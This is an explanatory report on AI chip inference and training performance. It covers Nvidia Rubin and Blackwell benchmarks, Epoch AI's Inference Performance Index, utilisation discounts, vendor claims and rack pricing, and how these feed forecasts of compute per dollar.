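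A language model first processes the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A simple model with 70 billion weights stored at FP4 takes up 35 GB, so a Rubin package with 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth can read all the weights about 550 times a second. Each pass needs about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 550 passes a second use 77 teraFLOP/s, or 0.2% of the package's dense FP4 speed.

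Operators avoid this waste by batching, so that each read of the weights serves many users at once. But each user also needs a cache of intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation, and the chip has to store and read each cache separately. Batches can be large when chats are short and the caches small, but once an agent has accumulated hundreds of thousands of tokens, memory capacity and bandwidth limit the batch size long before arithmetic does.

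Large models add a third limit, the links between packages, because each model is spread over many packages that must exchange data for every token. Better links can raise throughput even when the packages get no faster.

Epoch AI found that computational performance has historically doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth took 4.1 years and memory capacity about 4. Rubin departs from that pattern in bandwidth, which is 2.4 times Blackwell Ultra's, roughly the same as its gain in dense FP4, but its memory capacity hasn't grown.

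### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which tries to combine these limits. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at the same time on a fixed agentic workload. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The score depends on five hardware properties: arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for low-precision formats.

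GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Vera Rubin scores about 2.2 times as high as GB300, or about 18 times as high as the H200. The table compares these gains with the gains in the specifications.

| Measure | H200 to GB300 | GB300 to Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| TPP, dense | 3.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
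| Inference Performance Index | 8-fold | 2.2-fold |

Rubin is a larger step than Blackwell in FP8 speed, but Blackwell was the larger step on the index. No single listed specification explains Blackwell's gain. It probably came from adding FP4 circuits and linking 72 packages into one machine, whereas H200s usually came in groups of eight. NVIDIA gives similar reasons for GB300's results on another test. Rubin inherits both features, so its gain reflects ordinary improvements in bandwidth and arithmetic.

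Epoch AI then applied the index to its sales data. On 18 November, Li (2026) reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak FP8 compute grew 2.6-fold. The interval covers only uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, not the choice of workload.

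Blackwell chips explain most of the difference. By mid-2026 they supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of FP8 compute, so they provided about 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of FP8 compute as the rest of the fleet. Blackwell Ultra supplied 47% of agentic capacity, the original Blackwell 26%, and Google's TPUv7 about 14%.

The 4.6-fold rate is a poor basis for a forecast to 2030. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If shipments kept growing at that pace, growth of the whole stock would fall towards 3.3-fold a year, because older chips would make up a shrinking share of it. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Over the four years to mid-2030, capacity would multiply by about 450 at 4.6-fold annual growth, 120 at 3.3-fold and 46 at 2.6-fold.

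### Objections to a single number

The index describes a single, heavy workload. NVIDIA (2026) published data on context lengths from MLPerf Endpoints, a new industry benchmark for serving AI agents. In the longer coding and workflow sessions, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, though few sessions lasted that long. Requests in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, average about 27,000 tokens. A chip with modest memory and fast arithmetic would look better on either of these workloads than on one with 262,000 cached tokens.

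Some evidence supports choosing a heavy workload. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long-context agentic work now dominates the traffic of production systems, and the paper's benchmark goes up to a million tokens. If that trend continues to 2030, a heavy workload will be a better guide to demand than a short chat, though it would still mislead about batch jobs with short prompts.

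Required speed matters as much as context length. On MLPerf Endpoints, NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin with GB300 serving Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. Vera Rubin had about 11 times the throughput per kilowatt. Its throughput per package was 28 times higher, at 1,294 tokens per second against 46, compared with a 2.2-fold gain on the index. GB300 handled only one request per package in this test, while Vera Rubin handled 32. GB300 probably can't serve this model much faster than 50 tokens per second, which leaves it little room for batching, so a slower target would narrow the gap. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result.

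The index also leaves out software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would not change. But most of Nvidia's rivals have less mature software, so their chips could fall further short, which could make the ranking wrong.

Measured benchmarks avoid that problem, but their results depend on the software as well as the chip, and nobody can run them on a chip that does not exist yet. A forecaster can instead estimate an index score from announced specifications, as Epoch AI does for the chips it covers. This requires the vendor to have announced enough specifications, which Nvidia has not yet done for Feynman.

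Rankings also depend on who chooses the test conditions. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that, with all chips running at FP8, the TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on a single-turn workload. Nvidia designed its chips to run faster at FP4, so a buyer who can use FP4 would probably see a smaller gap. AMD claims up to 30% more throughput for its MI455X than for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* notes that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement with Nvidia's published result, in a scenario with no limit on response time.

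A deeper objection to per-chip figures is that capacity depends on how chips are combined into a system. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same accelerators can have very different capabilities in two configurations. Its example is Nvidia's plan for the Rubin CPX, in which one set of chips does the arithmetic-heavy work of processing prompts and another does the memory-heavy work of generating output. This raises throughput without changing any chip's peak speed or bandwidth, so a per-chip score misses the gain unless it assumes a configuration. Counting only high-bandwidth memory is also misleading, because Groq's LP30 keeps its data on the die and would score zero.

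Adding up a mixed fleet requires a weight for each chip. FP8 is the easiest weight to check, and it keeps a forecast comparable with Epoch AI's sales totals. A forecaster can recalculate with dense FP4 for training, while the index or bandwidth gives a better idea of how much inference the fleet can serve. The forecast needs to list shipments by chip type, because a reader who has only a total in H100e cannot change the weights.

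## From peak to delivered throughput

An H100e total measures peak throughput, the speed a fleet would reach if every arithmetic unit always had work to do. The best-documented large training runs got only about 35% to 40% of their chips' FP16 peak, and a chip generating text may use less than 5% of its FP4 peak. A forecast of useful compute therefore needs to discount peak throughput by an amount that differs between training and inference and shrinks as software improves.

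### Utilisation in training

For training, forecasters use model FLOP utilisation:

**utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

The numerator counts only the arithmetic the model needs, so repeated or wasted calculations lower the result. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, uses two (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to correct each weight, uses about four.

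Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, to work through the formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training set of 15.6 trillion tokens, and Meta's documentation for the model gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours.

- Each token needs 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion, FLOP.
- 30.84 million GPU-hours is 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, so each GPU processed about 140 tokens a second.
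- 140 tokens a second × 2.43 trillion FLOP is about 340 teraFLOP/s.
- The H100's dense FP16 peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, so utilisation was about 35%.

Meta itself reported 38% to 43%, but it measured those figures while the cluster was running, and the GPU-hours also include downtime.

The percentage of peak achieved depends on which number format the peak is quoted for. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, 37 billion weights used per token, and 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. The same calculation gives about 340 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 35% of the FP16 peak but only 17% of the FP8 peak. Because DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in FP8, 17% is the fairer measure of utilization.

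Utilisation can also fall when a team speeds up its run by switching to a lower-precision format, because the chip's peak is higher in that format. If Meta had moved its run to FP8 and processed 30% more tokens per second, each GPU would have delivered about 440 teraFLOP/s instead of 340, but utilisation would have fallen from 35% of the FP16 peak to 22% of the FP8 peak. Utilisation figures are comparable only if they are measured against the peak for the same format.

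### Where the rest of the speed goes

Limited memory bandwidth is the first reason accelerators deliver less than their peak throughput. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after loading it, so they keep the arithmetic units busy. Other steps load a lot of data and do little with it, so the units sit idle waiting for data. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerator platforms and recorded their power draw. Nvidia's A100 and H100 drew 75% to 100% of their rated power while processing a prompt but only about 50% to 60% while generating text, which fits with arithmetic units waiting for memory.

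*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) lists the bandwidth of links between GPUs inside a Blackwell rack as 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction, and that of typical links between racks as 50 to 100 GB/s. Work that leaves the rack therefore slows down sharply.

The MLPerf training benchmarks give a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost at scale. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's quality target on 256 Rubin packages in 17.65 minutes. This was 2.7 times as fast as on 256 GB200 packages (the original Blackwell in a rack), which implies about 48 minutes for GB200. One round earlier, Nvidia's best time for the same model was 2.02 minutes, and its largest run used 8,192 GB200 packages. If that run set the best time, 32 times as many packages trained the model about 24 times as fast, an efficiency of 74%. Communication explains only part of the lost 26%,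 because larger clusters also process bigger batches and so need more data to reach the target.

Failures also reduce delivered throughput. Most large runs are synchronous, so one broken GPU can stop thousands. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day stretch of Llama 3 training, nearly eight a day, but still kept effective training time above 90%. At least in a well-run cluster, failures therefore reduce throughput less than memory or communication does.

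The loss from immature software is the one that shrinks with time, as engineers write and tune kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the chip, for each generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that H100 kernels did not run on Blackwell, so engineers rewrote them from scratch, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels unchanged. Reused kernels work on the first day but don't reach Rubin's full speed. Rubin can also skip half of certain intermediate values to run its matrix units twice as fast, but early results from CoreWeave do not appear to use this feature, and Nvidia has published no accuracy data for it.

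### The decode limit

Arithmetic usually limits prefill, the phase of inference that processes the prompt, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, the phase that generates the answer. A short derivation shows how large a batch of users can get before more arithmetic stops helping.

Call the size of the weights *W*, the cache for each user's earlier tokens *K*, the number of users in the batch *B* and the memory bandwidth *M*. At each step the chip reads all the weights once and every user's cache once, and it produces one token per user:

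**speed per user ≤ M ÷ (W + B × K)**

**total tokens per second ≤ B × M ÷ (W + B × K)**

Peak FLOP/s appears in neither formula. As the batch grows, the total approaches *M ÷ K*, a ceiling that falls as conversations get longer.

The model in the earlier example fills 35 GB at FP4, and a conversation of 30,000 tokens adds about 5 GB of cache. Rubin's 288 GB of memory can hold the weights and 50 of these conversations. Generating one token for each conversation requires reading all 285 GB, which takes 15 milliseconds at 19.2 TB/s. Each user therefore gets at most 67 tokens a second, and the package produces at most about 3,400. The arithmetic for those tokens uses roughly 2% of Rubin's dense FP4 speed.

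Blackwell Ultra has the same memory capacity as Rubin and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. Each decode step takes 36 milliseconds, and the package serves about 1,400 tokens a second. Rubin serves 2.4 times as many, exactly the ratio of the two bandwidths, although its FP8 speed is 3.5 times as high. A chip with three times the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth would serve no more tokens per second during decode. It would process prompts faster, so the gain on a full workload depends on the share of time spent on prefill.

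Engineers have several ways to raise the ceiling:

- Speculative decoding has the model guess several tokens ahead and check them all in one pass, which spends idle arithmetic to save memory reads. With a version called multi-token prediction, Patel and colleagues measured a fall in the cost of serving DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens on the same hardware.
- Spreading one copy of a large model over more packages saves reads too. Across 32 packages, each reads about 21 GB of a 670 GB model. Groups of eight would each need a full copy.
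- Rubin can read weights stored in about 3.1 bits instead of 4.25. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would shrink from about 1,490 to 1,090 GB. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on how developers choose the stored values.

### Benchmark results

The table compares the gain in dense peak speed with the gain in delivered speed and the gain the vendor claimed. All figures are per package. Peak gains use FP4 speeds, except that the H100 figure is FP8 because the chip lacks FP4.

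| Test | Chips | Peak gain | Measured gain | Vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training, DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 packages | GB300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 1.9 | up to 2 |
| MLPerf Training, DeepSeek-V3, 256 packages | GB200 to Rubin | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek-R1, no time limit | GB300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 1.7 | up to 3.7 |
| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek-R1, 12.5 tokens/s per user | GB300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 2.3 | up to 3.7 |
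| MLPerf Inference, DeepSeek-R1, 67 tokens/s per user | GB300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 2.5 | up to 3.7 |
| MLPerf Inference, Qwen3-VL, 1.5-second limit | GB300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 3.7 | up to 3.7 |
| InferenceX, DeepSeek-R1 at FP4 | GB200 to GB300 | 1.5 | up to 1.1 | – |
| InferenceX, DeepSeek-R1, 116 tokens/s per user | H100 to GB200 | 5 | up to 98 | up to 30 |

In MLPerf Training, companies train a set model to a set quality and report the time. The claims in the table are close to the measurements because the companies calculated them from those times. NVIDIA (2026) claims up to twice Blackwell Ultra's performance for Rubin, and its DeepSeek-V3 result comes within a few percent of that. Gains vary by model. CoreWeave found Rubin 2.7 times as fast as GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, but only 1.9 times as fast on a single rack training Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Measured gains can also slightly exceed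 the peak gain. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that GB300, with 1.5 times the FP4 speed of GB200, trained up to 1.6 times as fast.

MLPerf Inference measures throughput under different limits on response time. The inference gains compare throughput per package, which is the system throughput in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* divided by the number of packages in the system. Without a time limit, a Rubin package generated about 16,400 DeepSeek-R1 tokens a second and a GB300 package about 9,400. The headline gain of 3.7-fold comes from one test, in which Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, had to answer within 1.5 seconds. With a 12-second limit, the gain on the same model was 1.9-fold.

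Rubin's lead grows as the required response gets faster, because faster responses force smaller batches, which leave bandwidth as the main limit. On DeepSeek-R1, Rubin led by factors of 2.3 and 2.5 in the two tests with time limits, close to the bandwidth ratio of 2.4. The Rubin entries are previews, so their software was probably far from finished.

Performance comparisons between vendors are less reliable than comparisons between two generations from the same vendor. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel submit different system sizes, models and scenarios, and that each company presents the results to highlight its strengths.

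SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX itself, so vendors have less control over the tests. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), which uses the benchmark's original name, describes nightly tests on hundreds of chips with several models and serving programs. The tests vary the number of simultaneous users to produce a curve of total throughput against speed per user for each chip. The prompts are random text, which prevents chips from reusing earlier results. This understates throughput in real services, where users often send the same text again. Nvidia and AMD supply hardware and help tune the settings, so the results depend partly on the vendors even though SemiAnalysis runs the tests.

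Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell Ultra's throughput gains did not match its specifications. At FP4, peak performance rose 1.5-fold but measured throughput rose at most 1.1-fold, which they suggest was because the software was not yet fully optimised for FP4. At FP8, peak performance and bandwidth stayed the same, but measured throughput rose up to 1.5-fold. The FP8 gain may come from the larger memory, which leaves room for larger batches.

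In 2024 Huang promised that a Blackwell rack would deliver up to 30 times the H100's inference performance. Many analysts, including SemiAnalysis, thought the comparison too favorable to Blackwell, but two years later Patel and colleagues measured a gain of up to 98-fold at 116 tokens a second per user. That ratio is inflated because the H100 could barely serve the model that fast. At 40 tokens a second per user, the gain in tokens per dollar was 9.7-fold.

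Much of the GB200 rack's advantage over the B200 server came from the links between its packages. The two use nearly the same chip, but the server joins only eight packages. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GB200 package produced just under three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight packages to handle.

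Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* uses recorded coding sessions, in which an agent reasons, calls tools and edits code over many turns. The inputs range from 1,000 to 131,000 tokens, half of the outputs are shorter than about 150 tokens, and most of each prompt is already in the cache. This is closer to how agents use chips than InferenceX's random prompts are. Artificial Analysis plots throughput per megawatt against output speed, so each system has a curve, and there is no single generational gain to compare with the specifications. Nvidia says that Rubin leads on AgentPerf, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, but the article doesn't say by how much.

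*The xPU-athalon* covers chips that the other benchmarks mostly leave out, but none from the Blackwell or Rubin generations. Golden and colleagues timed Llama 3.1 8B with small batches. Cerebras' CS-3, a chip the size of a silicon wafer, has 63 times the H100's peak speed and generated each token 4.4 times as fast. Groq's chip has about a tenth of the H100's peak speed and generated each token 3.3 times as fast, though the researchers timed it through Groq's online service. Both chips keep data in fast on-die memory. Ranking by peak FLOP/s would put the H100 ahead of Groq's chip, the reverse of this test's result, although Groq's chip loses its advantage on larger models, where hundreds of chips have to exchange data.

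### Gains from later software

A chip keeps getting faster after it ships. In MLPerf's September 2025 round, NVIDIA reported 2,907 DeepSeek-R1 tokens a second per GB300 package in the test with a limit of 12.5 tokens a second per user. Six months later Nebius, a cloud company, reached up to 2.7 times the debut throughput on the same kind of rack, according to NVIDIA (2026). Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports training gains on unchanged hardware of 20% to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model, and about 20% for AMD.

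Such software gains change comparisons between chip generations. Rubin's first result on the same DeepSeek-R1 test was 5.6 times GB300's first result but only 2.3 times GB300's result from the same round as Rubin's. A forecaster who uses the 5.6-fold figure attributes a year of Blackwell software improvements to the Rubin chip.

Software can change which of two chips is faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a serving program that compiles the whole decode phase into one continuously running kernel. On a 744-billion-weight model, a single B200 server running TileRT reached up to 500 tokens a second per user, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running standard programs. The comparison covers speed per user, not total throughput, and TileRT could presumably speed up GB300 as well.

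Older chips gain less from software updates. Patel and colleagues saw no change in the H200's speed with one serving program over four months, because it was already close to the theoretical limit, while AMD's newest chip, the MI355X, nearly doubled its throughput on one model in under two months. Golden and colleagues conclude that hardware matters more than software, and they found no significant change in Groq's speed over six months of updates. But turning off the standard optimisations on an H100 still made each token take up to 2.14 times as long. They also tested a small model on chips that were mostly several years old. A new rack of 72 packages running a very large model has much more to tune, which probably explains why Blackwell gained so much.

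### Taking apart a tenfold claim

In July 2026 CoreWeave claimed that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, and Nvidia promoted the same comparison. Ibarra and colleagues recalculated the comparison as cost per token, using their own estimates of an operator's cost to own and run each chip: $3.57 an hour for a Rubin package, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. At 150 tokens a second per user, the speed Nvidia highlighted, they found Rubin nearly eight times cheaper per token.

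The table splits the eightfold gain into its parts. The factors for response speed and software are rough because they rely on interpolating between the published figures for 100 and 200 tokens per second.

| Part | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chip and its faster links | 1.5 | cost advantage over GB200 in July 2026, at up to 100 tokens/s per user |
| Number format | 1 | both systems used NVFP4 |
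| Packages per rack | 1 | both racks link 72 |
| Response speed | about 1.4 | 150 instead of 100 tokens/s per user |
| Age of the Blackwell software | about 3.8 | GB200 results from 2025 instead of July 2026 |

The chip itself gives only a 1.5-fold cost advantage because Rubin costs 1.9 times as much per hour as GB200. That advantage corresponds to about 2.9 times the throughput per package, compared with a 3.5-fold gain in peak speed. The largest factor comes from comparing Rubin with a year-old Blackwell result, and its size also depends on the response speed. At low speeds, the 2025 GB200 cost a little over twice as much to run as Rubin, so a year of software improvements had cut Blackwell's running cost by a factor of only about 1.4.

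One argument for the old baseline is that Rubin's software is young too, so comparing both chips at the same age may show how Rubin will eventually perform. Ibarra and colleagues accept part of this argument and expect Rubin's lead to widen. But Rubin starts with Blackwell's kernels, so it probably already has some of the gains that took Blackwell a year to achieve, and expecting another 3.8-fold gain from software would be optimistic.

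The test was narrow. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack, an older model (DeepSeek-R1) and single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results. They expect Rubin to do better on long agentic sessions, where its bandwidth matters more.

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* has since claimed larger gains on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, with up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. NVIDIA measured the 30-fold figure itself, at 160 tokens a second per user on an agentic workload, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The ratio is probably so high because GB300 can barely serve this workload at that speed, as with the H100 at 116 tokens a second. A buyer who needs that speed gets a gain of that size, but the 1.7- to 2.5-fold gains on DeepSeek-R1 are a safer guide for forecasting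 total capacity.

### Discounts in forecasts

AI 2027's compute forecast assumes 40% utilisation, which its conversion rule turns into about 400 teraFLOP/s of FP16 work per H100e. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 runs both delivered about 340 teraFLOP/s, or 35%. The assumption is therefore roughly 15% too high for a whole run, including stops, but about right for the time the cluster is running. Both runs date from 2024, and the leading laboratories rarely publish figures for newer ones.

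For Rubin, 40% of peak looks too high at first, because training speed rose only 1.9-fold from Blackwell Ultra while total processing performance rose 2.3-fold. If Blackwell Ultra clusters reach 35%, Rubin clusters start at about 29%. A 20% gain from software, the bottom of the range Nvidia got from its latest round of training software, would bring them back to 35%. A forecaster who uses Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s inference speed as the peak would need to assume about 20% to get the same delivered work.

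A Vera Rubin rack counts as 630 H100e, so at 29% of its FP16 peak it delivers about 0.18 exaFLOP/s of training work. Multiplying the rack's FP8 peak of 1.26 exaFLOP/s by 40% would give 0.50 exaFLOP/s, almost three times as much. Most of that overestimate comes from applying a percentage measured against FP16 peak to an FP8 peak.

No single percentage of peak speed predicts inference throughput. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 74 billion FLOP for each generated token, so Rubin's 16,400 tokens a second take about 1.2 petaFLOP/s, or 3.5% of its dense FP4 speed. For GB300 the share is 4.6%. The true shares are somewhat higher, because this count leaves out processing the prompts and attending to earlier tokens. Assuming 40% of peak would overstate inference output roughly tenfold, so forecasters do better to start from measured tokens per second at a stated response speed.

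The discount matters less for growth rates than for totals. Constant utilisation cancels out of any ratio between two years, so only a change in utilisation alters the trend. New chips could cause such a change, because when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all compute ever shipped is less than a year old. If those chips ran 20% below their mature speed, the whole stock would deliver 12% less.

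Feynman could cause a larger initial drop in utilisation than Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues report that it belongs to a new architecture family and that engineers will have to rewrite many kernels, as they did for Blackwell. A forecaster could reasonably assume 25% utilisation in Feynman's first year and 35% afterwards, and would then have to exclude later software gains from any separate estimate of algorithmic progress. Speculative decoding, for example, raises tokens per chip, and a forecast that includes it as both higher utilisation and a better algorithm counts it twice.

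## Projecting FLOP per dollar

Nvidia's roadmap lists speeds and dates but no prices, so a forecaster has to estimate a rack's price before calculating how much compute a budget can buy. Large buyers also negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price may have been an eight-GPU A100 server, at $199,000 in 2020.

### How forecasters estimate a price

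Most estimates take prices from reports by journalists, bank analysts and occasionally executives. The reported prices often differ. In March 2024 analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, and six months later SemiAnalysis said that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. Some reports also don't distinguish the price of a bare chip from that of a complete server.

Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, which works out to an average price of $25,000. Both of his numbers look rounded. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would put the average nearer $30,000.

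The remaining method starts from what the chip costs to make:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a margin of 75% to 80% implies a price of $25,600 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this method less than reported prices, because outsiders don't know Nvidia's margin on any one product. The method is still useful for a chip that nobody has bought yet.

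Epoch AI combines the evidence into these ranges:

| Chip | Price range per package |
|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| B200, in a GB200 rack | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | $38,000–49,000 |

Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks, so Epoch AI starts from rack prices and subtracts the cost of networking and of parts that other companies supply. Figures for the price of a GB200 rack range from $2.6 million (HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis). For the B300, Epoch AI adds 10% to 20%, mainly because the chip has about 100 GB more memory.

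### What a Rubin rack costs

In May 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that a Vera Rubin rack would cost large cloud companies about $7.8 million, against about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The estimate includes $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each CPU. Wallstreetcn (2026) adds that $7.8 million is what the contract manufacturers that assemble the racks would charge, and that the price could fall to about $6.7 million if a cloud company bought the memory modules itself. The buyer would still pay for those modules, so the lower figure probably understates the full cost.

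In June the research firm Bernstein estimated $9.1 million. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜) attributes the gap to memory prices. Bernstein expects Rubin's HBM4 memory to rise from about $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, and Nvidia to pass the increase on. GPUs make up $3.96 million of Bernstein's total, memory and storage about $3.2 million, and networking about $1.3 million.

Both banks list HBM4 separately from the GPU, although Nvidia sells the two in one package. The $55,000 figure therefore seems to exclude the memory. Adding 288 GB of HBM4 brings the package to about $60,000 at the mid-2026 memory price and $70,000 at Bernstein's 2027 price.

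The lower estimates probably suit 2026 and the higher ones 2027. Shilov reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it has already agreed, and plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027.

Using rack prices instead of the H100's price also corrects the rough check on Rubin's first quarter of sales. At $7.8 million a rack, $20 billion of revenue pays for about 2,600 racks instead of 8,000. The corrected number would be somewhat higher if Nvidia receives only part of the rack's price.

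### Three prices for the same chip

Forecasters divide a chip's speed by the price of the chip, by the price of the server it sits in, or by the total cost of ownership, which adds the building, electricity and other running costs over the chip's life. The last of these needs a small calculation:

**total cost of ownership = server price + facility power × (building cost per kW + electricity per kW-year × years)**

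Most of the inputs come from Bernstein. Buildings and power equipment cost about $15,000 per kilowatt, and electricity costs $1,300 per kilowatt a year at a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bernstein spreads the cost over six years and treats staff costs as negligible. It fits 3,557 Rubin racks into a gigawatt, or 3.9 kilowatts per package. Its budget for a Blackwell site implies about 2.2 kilowatts per package if a rack costs $4 million and the buildings cost the same. Doubling the H100's 700 watts gives 1.4 kilowatts.

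The table shows the cost per package and, in brackets, the peak FP8 speed that one dollar buys, in billions of FLOP/s.

| Denominator | H100 | B300 | Rubin, 2026 prices | Rubin, 2027 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $26,000 (76) | $43,000 (116) | $60,000 (292) | $70,000 (250) |
| Server price | $35,000 (57) | $56,000 (90) | $108,000 (162) | $126,000 (138) |
| Total cost, six years | $67,000 (30) | $106,000 (47) | $197,000 (89) | $215,000 (81) |

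The H100's server price comes from public listings. Large cloud companies paid only about $24,000 per GPU by 2025, so the estimate here understates the FLOP per dollar they got from the H100.

At 2026 prices, Rubin offers 2.5 times the B300's FLOP per dollar by chip price but only 1.8 times by server price, because the other parts of the rack have risen in price faster than the GPU. A forecaster who applies the 2.5-fold gain to a budget for whole racks overstates the Rubin compute that budget would buy by about 40%.

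FLOP per dollar of total cost of ownership rises 1.9-fold, but this gain depends heavily on Bernstein's power estimate. Nvidia's site specifications imply 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin package, which would lower the total cost to $165,000 and raise the gain to 2.2-fold. The hourly operating costs that Ibarra and colleagues estimated for the two chips imply a 2.3-fold gain, so Bernstein's estimate may be too high. The calculation also assigns the building's full cost to one generation of chips, although the building will outlast them.

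Bernstein reports 2,520 petaFLOP/s of FP8 for the Rubin rack and 720 for the Blackwell rack, exactly twice Nvidia's figures. The 3.5-fold ratio between the two racks is right, but any FLOP per dollar calculated from Bernstein's speeds is twice what it should be.

Delivered performance per dollar varies much more than peak performance per dollar. Besides the 1.5-fold advantage over GB200 described earlier, Ibarra and colleagues give a headline figure of fivefold. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reported that Nvidia claims about one-tenth of GB200's cost per token. A forecast of installed FLOP/s needs the peak figures.

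### The long-run trend

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips sold in a quarter, divides it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, and fits a curve to the twelve quarters through the end of 2025. It uses chip prices, not server prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

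Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The twelve quarters of data cover barely one change of hardware generation, so a trend fitted to either half alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

Epoch AI's previous estimate, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was lower and appeared just before Blackwell sales took off. Estimates also depend on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses peak 32-bit speed, which excludes performance in the shorter formats that AI developers now use.

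A comparison over a longer period supports the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 5.5 times the price of Nvidia's P100 at its 2016 launch and about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year, though the comparison covers only two chips and ignores what buyers bought in between.

Rubin roughly continues the trend. Measured in TPP, it gives 1.7 times the B300's performance per dollar of chip price at 2026 prices and 1.4 times at 2027 prices. The B300 went on sale about fifteen months earlier, and the trend predicts about a 1.65-fold gain over that time. Rubin's gain is larger in FP8 because the B300 is relatively slow at that precision.

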